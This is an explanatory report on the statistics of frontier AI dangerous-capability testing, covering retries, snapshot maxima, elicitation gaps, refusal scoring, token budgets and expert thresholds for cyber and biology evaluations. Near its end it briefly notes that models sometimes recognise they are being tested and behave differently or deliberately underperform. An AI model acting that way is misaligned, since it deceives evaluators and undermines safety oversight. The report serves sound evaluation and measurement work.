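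A developer that runs each task several times has to decide what counts as success. It can report the average success rate, the share of tasks the model solves in at least one of $k$ tries, or the share it solves in all $k$ tries. If a task has success rate $p$ and the tries are independent, the expected values for that task are $p$, $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$.

Whether the best score or the average is more relevant depends on the attacker. Somebody writing a software exploit can test it and ask the model again if it fails, so one success in many tries is enough. A novice following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out that they were wrong, and can't tell which of ten answers is right, so the average matters more. The average is also more relevant to an attack on a defended network if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

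Success in every try matters when an AI system has to work without anybody checking it. This applies to a long autonomous attack that a single mistake would end, and to Anthropic's threshold for AI that could replace its researchers. The same measure is useful for safeguards. In one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI gives an automated attacker $n$ attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them.

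The three measures can differ widely or be identical, depending on how difficulty is spread across tasks. Each row of this table has the same average over five tries. The middle row assumes that the success rates in the invented evaluation follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve that statisticians often use for proportions.

| Task set | Average | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
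| Every task has a 60% success rate | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| The invented evaluation | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| The model always solves 60% of tasks and never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Real results tend to lie between the extremes. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four.

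If every task were equally hard for Sol and its tries were independent, it would have solved $1-0.441^4$, or 96%, of the tasks within four tries. Its actual score was 27 points lower. Sol solved only about 29% of the tasks it failed at first when given three more tries, so most of its failures were on tasks it could rarely or never do. Astra solved about 93% of the tasks it failed at first, which suggests that most of those failures were bad luck.

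These pairs of numbers also give a rough idea of how much of the variance lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. If success rates again follow a beta distribution, the between-task share on SRE-Bench is about 70% for Sol and about 20% for Astra. Running each task five times instead of once would cut Astra's standard error by about 40% and Sol's by only 12%.

The number of tries is especially important for ruling out a capability. In the last section, 59 failures on 59 tasks ruled out an average success rate of 5% or more. Suppose the true rate is just under 5%. The model might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the others, so retrying wouldn't help an attacker. Or it might have a 5% chance on every task, and then at least one of 20 tries at a task would succeed about 64% of the time. A test with one run per task can't distinguish these cases. So although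 extra runs per task add little precision to the estimated average, a developer needs them if the threat is an attacker who keeps trying.

Pooling results can hide variation between runs, as ExploitBench shows. The test has 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Anthropic gave each model five trials on each flaw under each of two conditions, for a total of 410 trials per model. In one condition, it prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Across both conditions, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Claude Mythos 5 produced 132.

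The 99 exploits could come from as few as ten flaws, exploited almost every time, or from all 41, exploited two or three times each. A software maker would want to know which, and the uncertainty in Opus 5's 24% success rate also depends on it. The margin would be about 4 points on either side if all 410 trials were independent, but about 13 points if each flaw were exploited either in every trial or in none.

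Anthropic also reports a figure that appears to credit a stage of an attack if any of three randomly chosen trials reached it. Opus 5 captured 63% of the stages in an average trial when prompted to continue, and 70% by this more generous count. Drawing three trials at random adds noise that a simple formula would remove. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $K$ trials, the share of all possible sets of $k$ trials that contain a success is

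$$1-\binom{K-c}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}.$$

With one success in five trials and $k=3$, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ trials is 60%. This estimate uses all ten possible sets of three trials rather than a single set drawn by chance.

Outside testers also count the tasks a model solves at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. More attempts can raise this count but never lower it, so it means little without the number of attempts.

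### The highest score of several snapshots

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic ran its biology tests of Claude Opus 5 on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, which has no safeguards against harmful requests. For each test, it reported the highest score any of them reached, to estimate the model's maximum capability.

Two of these tests are long virology tasks that cover acquiring, designing and synthesizing a virus. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, so 0.80 serves as an indicator threshold. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one task, 0.002 above the threshold, and 0.872 on the other.

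The highest of several scores tends to be too high, because choosing it selects for good luck as well as ability. Suppose several snapshots are equally able and their scores differ only by random noise that follows a bell curve. On average, the best of three exceeds their true score by 0.85 standard deviations of that noise, the best of five by 1.16, and the best of eight by 1.42.

All the snapshots attempt the same tasks, so their scores differ only because of run-to-run noise. In the invented evaluation, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.027, and the best score among eight snapshots would be about 0.04 too high. With one run per task instead of five, it would be about 0.09 too high.

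Anthropic says only that it tested "multiple" snapshots. If it tested eight equally able snapshots, and each score had noise of 0.027, the true score behind a best result of 0.802 would be about 0.76. With three snapshots it would be about 0.78, which is also below the threshold. But snapshots are seldom equally able, and if one is clearly better than the rest, its high score mostly reflects its ability rather than luck.

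Taking the maximum score is cautious when the aim is to rule a capability out. If eight equally able snapshots are exactly at a threshold, any one of them will score below it half the time, but all eight will do so only 0.4% of the time. A developer that clears the model only when its best snapshot scores below the threshold will therefore rarely miss a crossing because of run-to-run noise. Taking the maximum does not correct errors that the snapshots share. If the tasks happen to be unusually hard for the model, or the prompts are poor, all eight scores will be too low.

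The maximum score is misleading when used to rule a capability in. Suppose the snapshots' true score is one standard deviation below the threshold. A single snapshot would cross it by luck 16% of the time, and the best of eight would cross it 75% of the time. Comparing models by their maximum scores can also mislead. A model with eight snapshots would have an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations over a model with three, just from having more tries.

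Anthropic could check the 0.802 score by running the best-scoring snapshot again and averaging only the new runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends tuning prompts on one set of tasks and reporting results from another. The answer mattered little in this case because Anthropic was already treating models weaker than Opus 5 as able to help make known biological weapons, and it applied the corresponding safeguards.

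For some tests, Anthropic uses the average score across attempts. In one, the model studies a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences. Opus 5 made eight attempts, and its average beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. One attempt also beat the top human at predicting the scores of the best sequences, but that compares the luckiest of eight attempts with the best of 57 people, whose score probably includes some luck as well.

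Having few runs can also make a comparison between models misleading, even when nobody selects the best score. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, partly because Opus 5 seemed weaker than Mythos 5 in a 24-hour trial. Each model had to plan a $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other.

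If the two models were equally able and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time, so the counts alone are very weak evidence. Anthropic also examined the runs and found that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, which is more informative than the score. It acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale, but it still relies too heavily on three runs, given that the automated tests showed Opus 5 level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead.

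### Twelve runs on one network

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a test with more runs and a much clearer result. The test used Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated company network for practicing attacks, and the designers of this one did not plant a route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their safeguards off, broke into the network "in every completed run" and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

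A model's success rate can depend on whether only completed runs are counted. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out gives 11 of 11 and a one-sided 95% lower bound of 76% on the success rate. Counting it as a failure gives 11 of 12 and a bound of 66%. GPT-6 Astra can usually break into this network under either count.

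In other tests, leaving out incomplete runs could change the result considerably, because a struggling model takes longer and the equipment has more time to fail. Suppose successful runs take 5 hours, failed runs take 24, and any run has a 2% chance per hour of crashing. About 10% of the runs that would have succeeded crash, compared with 38% of those that would have failed. A model with a true success rate of 50% would then appear to succeed in 59% of completed runs. The bias could also lower the score, for example if successful attacks tended to crash the simulation. A developer can address both biases by reporting how many runs it started and how the score changes if every incomplete run counts as a failure or as a success.

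Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success was not a fluke, but all twelve were on the same network, so $n$ is 1 in the variance formula. If the between-task variance for company networks were 0.15, as in the invented evaluation, the standard error for networks in general would be at least 0.39, however many runs were made. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so a few runs on each of a dozen networks would be better evidence of whether a model meets it than a dozen runs on one network.

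Press coverage also picked out the best run. Constantin's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), matches the quickest of the twelve runs. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest run is relevant to an attacker who can start many at once, but a defender who wants to know how much warning to expect would also need the typical time.

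An earlier result from the same institute was less decisive. On a 32-step range called The Last Ones, one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, as Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. The newer version may well be better, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

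The Zero Energy test also had a flaw that more runs could not average out. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was defending the network. Sol's failure on the same range suggests that the head start wasn't enough by itself, at least if Sol had it too. To find out how much it helped the Astra models, the institute would have to rerun the test without the error.

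## Ability that the test failed to bring out

While the head start on Zero Energy could only have raised the models' scores, most faults in how evaluators run a capability test lower scores. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool, for example, can make a model fail a task it is able to do, but a model can seldom complete a task that is beyond it. This creates an elicitation gap, the difference between the ability a test brought out and what a determined user could bring out.

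The gap is a particular problem for a developer that wants to rule out a capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test brought out the model's full ability. OpenAI similarly describes its tests of Astra as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". An upper bound of 20% on a success rate therefore applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget used in the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI ability, argues that a claim about ability that omits these conditions is only a claim about a test configuration.

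Scores can also be too high. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be partly due to memory, and evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts until a score rises may get prompts that suit only that test. To avoid this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploring, using 70 to 80% of the tasks for adjusting the prompts, and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. On a small test of 22 tasks, this leaves only four to seven for the final score, and a model that failed all of six could still have a true success rate of 39%. Adjusting the prompts on a different test of the same kind would avoid using up tasks needed for the final score.

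The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that for biology and chemistry, even the direction of the total error is unclear, partly because evaluators usually test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. But poor elicitation mostly makes tests underestimate ability, and evaluators can measure some of that error.

### Refusals

OpenAI allows for refusals by scoring its tests of laboratory knowledge twice, counting refusals first as failures and then as successes. If $c$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly and $r$ is the share it refuses, the two scores are $c$ and $c+r$, and the score the model would get if it never refused should lie between them. A third option, $c/(1-r)$, leaves out the refused questions. The table shows all three scores for Astra. OpenAI published $c$ and $c+r$, and the third score follows from them.

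| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes | Indicator threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |

Only the tacit-knowledge result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. That test has 60 multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn by doing the work, and the scores correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. Astra would fall short of the threshold only if it knew the answers to nine or fewer of the 16 questions it refused. It got 86% of the other 44 right, so that seems unlikely unless it tends to refuse questions it can't answer.

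Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training, which made the model refuse more often, rather than to greater ability. This upper figure becomes less informative as developers get better at training models to refuse.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, excludes refused questions from its scores. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on a virology test, calculated this way, as about 61%. SecureBio explains that such scores describe the questions a model answered, not the help users could get from the released product.

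Models refuse questions that look dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the rest, so a score based only on the questions they answer may misstate their ability. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4, scored higher on a test about human pathogens. But Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions, so its true score could have been anywhere from under 10% to over 90%. SecureBio's charts use different symbols to mark refusal rates above 25% and above 90%, but printing the whole possible range would be clearer.

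Some refusals also contain answers. On a test of getting DNA orders past safety screening, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of the time but typically still submitted a partly correct solution. On one task in another test, every run included a refusal, and the model still earned marks. Leaving these runs out discards evidence of ability. It is better to report the score both with and without the refused runs, as SecureBio does for some tests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, goes further and reports knowledge, refusals and the harmfulness of answers as separate measures, each with its own uncertainty.

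Refusal rates can change quickly. With outside filters switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received refused 2.1% of requests on a later screening test. SecureBio told OpenAI, and the next version refused all of them, so no refusal-corrected score can be calculated for it. The same model can also respond differently to the same prompts on different days, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of a set of harmless biology questions to 57%. Evaluators therefore need to report the model version, safeguard settings and date with each score.

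### Models that don't refuse

A more direct remedy is to test a helpful-only model. OpenAI tested both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra, with mixed results. In predicting how mutations change the function of SHP2, a human protein, the ordinary model explained 0.40 of the variation in the laboratory results, and the helpful-only model explained 0.35. The helpful-only model did slightly better on the test of how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, with 0.45 against 0.42. It also had a lower error score when predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve, at 12.58 against 13.13. No score crossed its indicator threshold.

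A real elicitation gap can't be negative, because anyone who can get 0.40 from the ordinary model can use it instead of the helpful-only version. The difference between the two scores must therefore include something besides refusals. Training a model differently can weaken unrelated skills, and if the ordinary model rarely refused on this test, there was little for the helpful-only version to recover.

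Chance is another possibility. The SHP2 data cover 411 mutations, and OpenAI gave the model results for about half of them. With roughly 200 left to predict, a score near 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is as large as the difference. (Both versions faced the same mutations, which cancels some of this error, but run-to-run variance adds to it.)

A developer could separate these explanations by giving both versions harmless tasks of the same kind, which neither would refuse. If the helpful-only model scored five points lower on those, its different training probably lowered its score on the dangerous tasks by about five points too. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable for a developer trying to rule out a capability to use the higher of the two scores, as OpenAI did for SHP2.

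### Tools and prompts

A language model on its own can only produce text. To carry out a long task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to other programs, returns the results and keeps it working. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Another team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. No confidence interval around the 5% would have come close to 71%. Newer models may depend less on scaffolds because developers train them to use tools, so a better scaffold could make less difference today.

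The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its staff a checklist of methods to try. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticize one another. Citing research in general, it says such methods could improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. The buffer in Anthropic's first safety policy was sixfold. Good elicitation could have used up most of that buffer or exceeded it more than threefold, although Anthropic's tests would already have included some of these methods.

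Evaluators can run the test with and without each method to measure how much it adds. If the last few methods each raised the score by several points, another would probably raise it further. If the last five added nothing, the remaining gap between the score and the model's ability is likely to be smaller, at least for methods of that kind.

They can also ask a second team to get the best score it can without seeing how the first team worked. This has in effect happened on the virology test in the table, which SecureBio wrote and also ran on an earlier version of Astra. Leaving out refusals, SecureBio got 57.8% and OpenAI's results imply 60.2%. The close scores suggest that neither team missed an easy improvement that the other found, though both could have missed the same one.

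OpenAI had its security experts supervise Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system but did not let them offer ideas, because it wanted to measure what the model could do alone. OpenAI notes that in most such research, a person works with the model and steers it away from dead ends. A skilled attacker would do the same, so the experiment may understate what such an attacker could achieve with Astra.

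### Tokens and hours

The browser attack first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That first success was against a version that lacked some of the usual defenses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that a model can read and write, because tokens determine the cost. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much ability tests miss because of these limits. They gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five tests, with ten runs per task and far larger budgets than usual. When a model ran out of room for its earlier work, it wrote a summary and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it was told whether each one was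 correct. The last column of the table gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
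| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as much as scores on FrontierMath. The total gain on TerminalBench looks small because its budget grew by only about a third. HealthBench scores did level off early. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

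Feedback can also bring out more ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. An attacker can get this feedback by trying out an exploit, so a cyber test without it would underestimate what the model can do.

McFadyen and colleagues also looked at 71 hacking tasks on which AISI had run ten models with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. To judge whether a model had reached its limit, they calculated the slope of its score $y$ at the largest budget $B$, in points per tenfold increase in tokens:

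$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

They counted growth as weak if $g$ was below 1, and all ten models were above that. But this threshold is very low, because in 355 runs (five attempts at each of 71 tasks), two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to exceed it. The slope needs a confidence interval, as the score does.

Other results leave little doubt that larger token budgets improve hacking performance. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the score by roughly the same number of points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern, with no plateau, for seven models on two cyber ranges.

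AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Whether these models reached a threshold of one working day would therefore depend on how many tokens the test allowed.

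The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, or somewhat more slowly, so evaluators can check in advance whether a budget is large enough. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. By the same relationship, an attack that takes an expert 200 hours might need 150 to 300 million tokens, so a failure at 50 million would be almost meaningless. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more tokens no longer allow a model to complete new tasks.

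Cost only partly justifies small token budgets. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60, although the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeated runs. A flat performance curve can also mislead, because a time limit or a poor scaffold can stop a model from using extra tokens.

### Further training and later improvements

Someone with a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can train it further on examples of a dangerous task. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and thieves might steal those of a closed one. A helpful-only model doesn't refuse requests, but it hasn't had this extra training, so testing it doesn't measure what such an attacker could do.

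Evaluators can estimate the effect by fine-tuning a copy of the model on some tasks and testing it on others of the same kind. Specialized products offer a rougher comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-sciences model and includes the same protein, coronavirus and viral-evolution tests OpenAI used for Astra. If the specialized model scored clearly higher, that would give some idea of how much training in a field can add. Barnett and Thiergart point out that all such methods are limited because evaluators can train a model on known software flaws but have no examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

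After a release, users share better prompts, programmers build better scaffolds, and more people can afford larger budgets as prices fall. Developers also update the models. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges.

If a developer retested its old models every year with the latest tools, it would learn how far its earlier scores had understated the models' abilities. It could use that record to judge how much more ability future tools might bring out of its newest models.

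Models also sometimes recognize that they are taking a test and behave differently, and a model could deliberately underperform. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report whenever a model expresses awareness of being tested, and warns that a model may be aware without expressing it.

### A precise score of zero

OpenAI's retired protein-binding test shows that a precise score can be a poor measure of a model's ability. Astra scored 0.0% at picking which of five proteins binds to a target, although the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra's confidence interval is narrow, with an upper bound of at most 6.7%, far below the indicator threshold.

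The model's score of zero does not rule the ability out. It missed on all 43 target proteins, and a model guessing at random would do that only about one time in 15,000. Something other than ignorance or bad luck must have produced the score.

OpenAI does not explain the fall. Refusals are an unlikely cause, since a helpful-only model also scored 0.0%. The variable name that revealed the number of binders would have raised scores, not lowered them. The answer format is a more likely cause, because OpenAI did not tell the models that each set contained exactly one binder. If the grader accepts only the exact set, a model that always names two proteins will score zero, even if one of them is always right.

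A similar effect could explain Sol's score. A model that guessed at random, marking each candidate as a binder with a probability of 20%, would get the exact set right with probability $0.2\times0.8^4$, or about 8%, which is very close to Sol's 7.6%. Perhaps neither score measured any knowledge of protein binding.

The interval around zero would be equally narrow whether Astra lacked the ability or had it but answered in the wrong form. To find out which, OpenAI could tell the model that exactly one of the five candidates binds, or it could have the model rank them and then count how often the binder comes first. Evaluators can also add a few very easy sets in the same format. If a strong model fails those too, the problem is in the test.

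If a newer model scores lower than an older one, that alone doesn't prove the test was faulty. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A score far below chance is much stronger evidence of a fault, and a developer that gets one should treat the test as uninformative.

### How to put the gap into words

Most developers that describe their elicitation list the methods they used. A list helps others repeat the test, but it doesn't show how much ability remains hidden. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point. The developer named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but did not show that its efforts would match those of a likely attacker. The list is more useful if it includes how much each method raised the score.

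A performance curve gives more information where the budget is the main limit. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a rise of about 18 points for each tenfold increase. If the indicator threshold were 35%, the model would fall short at 50 million tokens but would probably reach it at about 95 million, which would cost an attacker tens of dollars per attempt. Reporting the trend along with the 30% score would therefore lead to a different verdict than reporting the score alone. However, a curve covers only what the developer varied, and a straight-line trend must flatten before it reaches 100%.

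For everything else, the developer can add an allowance to the upper bound, ideally based on retests of earlier models. Suppose that later methods raised the scores of five earlier models by 3, 4, 6, 9 and 14 points. The developer might then allow 14 points for the new model, raising Sol's upper bound on Sandbox Bench from 20% to 34%. If the new model resembles the earlier ones, there is still a one-in-six chance that later methods will raise its score by more than they raised any of the other five. With 19 earlier models, that chance would fall to 5%.

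A developer without such a record could start from AISI's range of five to twenty times more training compute. If its test scores have risen by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that range corresponds to about 7 to 13 points, minus any gains from its own elicitation. The developer could add this amount to its score or, with the same effect, keep a safety margin of that size below the threshold. Toxicologists make a comparable adjustment when they divide a dose by an assessment factor.

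Expert judgment can cover causes for which there are no data. Experts might, for example, give a 10% chance that a skilled team with a million dollars could push the model over the threshold within a year. Because this forecast specifies the team's resources and a deadline, it can be checked if somebody funds such a team. Forecasts by the developer's own staff deserve less trust because their employer has an interest in the answer, but OpenAI already surveys outside experts about its biology thresholds and could ask them this question too.

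A developer that makes no allowance for ability the test failed to bring out is assuming that the allowance should be zero. Zero is harder to defend than 5 or 20 points, because better methods and larger budgets have repeatedly raised the scores of models that did not change. Any particular number is still somewhat arbitrary. Experts could defend 5 points or 20 with similar arguments, and a developer could choose whichever gives the verdict it wants, especially if it picks the number after seeing the score. An allowance that is too large also does harm, since hardly any model could then be cleared.

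The right allowance also depends on the attacker. AISI points out that attackers differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. A lone novice may get less out of a model than the developer's own test did, so the allowance for that threat could reasonably be zero. A government with stolen weights could get much more, so a model's score might be low enough to clear it for the novice but not for the government.

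## How indicator thresholds are set and what they stand for

After adding any allowance to a score, a developer compares the result with an indicator threshold. The threshold is also an estimate, because nobody has measured the score at which a model would start to have the dangerous ability. Developers set it by asking experts, testing experts, or looking at what existing tools can do.

### Fourteen experts and three numbers

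OpenAI set indicator thresholds for three new tests of Critical biological capability using rounds of internal discussion and its survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds are 0.60 for the SHP2 protein test, 0.75 for the bat coronavirus test, and 9.40 for the viral-evolution test, where a lower score is better. For each test, OpenAI says that setting a threshold "is difficult", and it calls its approach preliminary.

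The 9.40 threshold has some support from data, because OpenAI also looked at how well a simple statistical baseline predicts mutations in one line of the experiment from those in other lines. The other two thresholds depend on expert opinion alone, and OpenAI's system card does not give the spread of the experts' answers.

Readers would learn a lot from the spread of the experts' answers. Suppose the experts had named these scores as worrying on the SHP2 test: 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The average is 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.69, so another panel of 14 could easily have produced a threshold of 0.55. Two of the experts would already be worried by Astra's score of 0.40. If all 14 had answered between 0.55 and 0.65, the average could still be 0.60, but Astra's score would worry none of them.

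Surveying more experts would narrow the interval around the average, but the experts would still disagree. With the average as its threshold, the developer would clear a model that scored 0.59, although six of the 14 consider that score worrying. A developer that fears missed crossings more than false alarms could set the threshold at 0.50 instead, so that at most three of the 14 would object to clearing a model below it. (Regulators in other fields have formal procedures for questioning experts and combining their answers.)

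Uncertainty about where to set a threshold can matter more than uncertainty in the score. On the AAV test, Astra predicted values for 1,100 sequences and scored 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600 that OpenAI based on internal and external expert guidance. If the sequences are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's score is about 0.48 to 0.57, which is entirely below the threshold. A threshold of 0.55 would fall inside that interval, and testing Astra on 10,000 more sequences wouldn't help in choosing between 0.55 and 0.60.

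OpenAI has also tied a threshold to an existing tool. In one test, models competed against Ledidi, a free program, at designing DNA sequences. OpenAI set the threshold at a 90% win rate, partly because Ledidi is simple and widely available, so beating it only some of the time would mean little. Astra won 11% of the time. Another program scored the designs by predicting how well they would bind, and OpenAI later retired the test because a better score might only mean that a model had learned to copy that program's mistakes.

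*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a newer test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory. Saying so is more honest than giving an arbitrary number. But if OpenAI picks a threshold later, readers will wonder whether the model's score influenced the choice. The same doubt applies to the three thresholds above, because OpenAI introduced them in the document that reported Astra's results. OpenAI says it was working on the new tests before it began testing Astra, but a dated record of the thresholds would show whether it chose them before it saw the results.

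### Human baselines have error bars too

For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI mostly compares models with people. On SecureBio's virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31%, treats it as the 80th percentile, and uses it as the indicator threshold.

Choosing the 80th percentile is a policy decision. A model that scored 25% would beat the average virologist but still fall below the indicator threshold. Yet the High threshold concerns help for novices, who might learn a good deal from an average virologist. For its tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI instead uses the experts' consensus score of 80%, which treats their most common answer to each question as the group's answer. Groups usually do better than their typical member, so this standard is probably harder to meet.

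A baseline from a few dozen people also has sampling error, because other experts would have scored differently. If $M$ is the model's score and $B$ the human baseline, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}(M-B)=\sqrt{\text{SE}(M)^2+\text{SE}(B)^2}.$$

(The difference is somewhat more precise than this if the model and the experts answer the same questions.)

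If the 36 virologists' scores follow a bell curve, the two published results for them imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, which gives their average a standard error of 1.9 points. Astra's score of 55.8% on 322 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points. Astra's lead of 33.7 points over the average virologist therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% interval of about 27 to 40 points.

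A percentile is harder to estimate than an average. For scores with standard deviation $s$ among $n$ experts, the standard error of the 80th percentile is roughly

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{0.84^2}{2n}}.$$

The table applies this to three of OpenAI's tests. It assumes that experts' scores vary as much on the other two tests as on the virology test, counts Astra's refusals as failures, and treats the questions as independent.

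| Test | Experts | Indicator threshold | Standard error of threshold (points) | Astra's score minus threshold (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 2.2 | +24.8 | 18 to 32 |
| ProtocolQA | 19 | 54% | 3.0 | −12.6 | −24 to −2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 3.8 | +12.0 | 1 to 23 |

The virology result is clear, but the other two are less secure than they look. If the TroubleshootingBench threshold is treated as exact, it falls inside Astra's interval only when the correlation between questions on the same protocol reaches about 0.74. If the threshold's own error is included, a correlation of 0.25 is enough. On ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four High tests on which Astra fell short, the interval includes zero if refusals count as successes.

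Without the bell-curve assumption, twelve experts are too few to set a 95% upper limit on the 80th percentile, because there is a 7% chance ($0.8^{12}$) that all twelve are below that percentile.

Anthropic's RNA design test has a larger baseline of 57 participants, and Claude Opus 5's average score beat the group's 75th percentile. The 95% interval for the true 75th percentile among people like the participants runs from roughly the 36th to the 50th person's score, counting up from the lowest. Opus 5 would need to beat the 50th person's score, at about the group's 88th percentile, for a reader to be confident that it is better than three quarters of such people.

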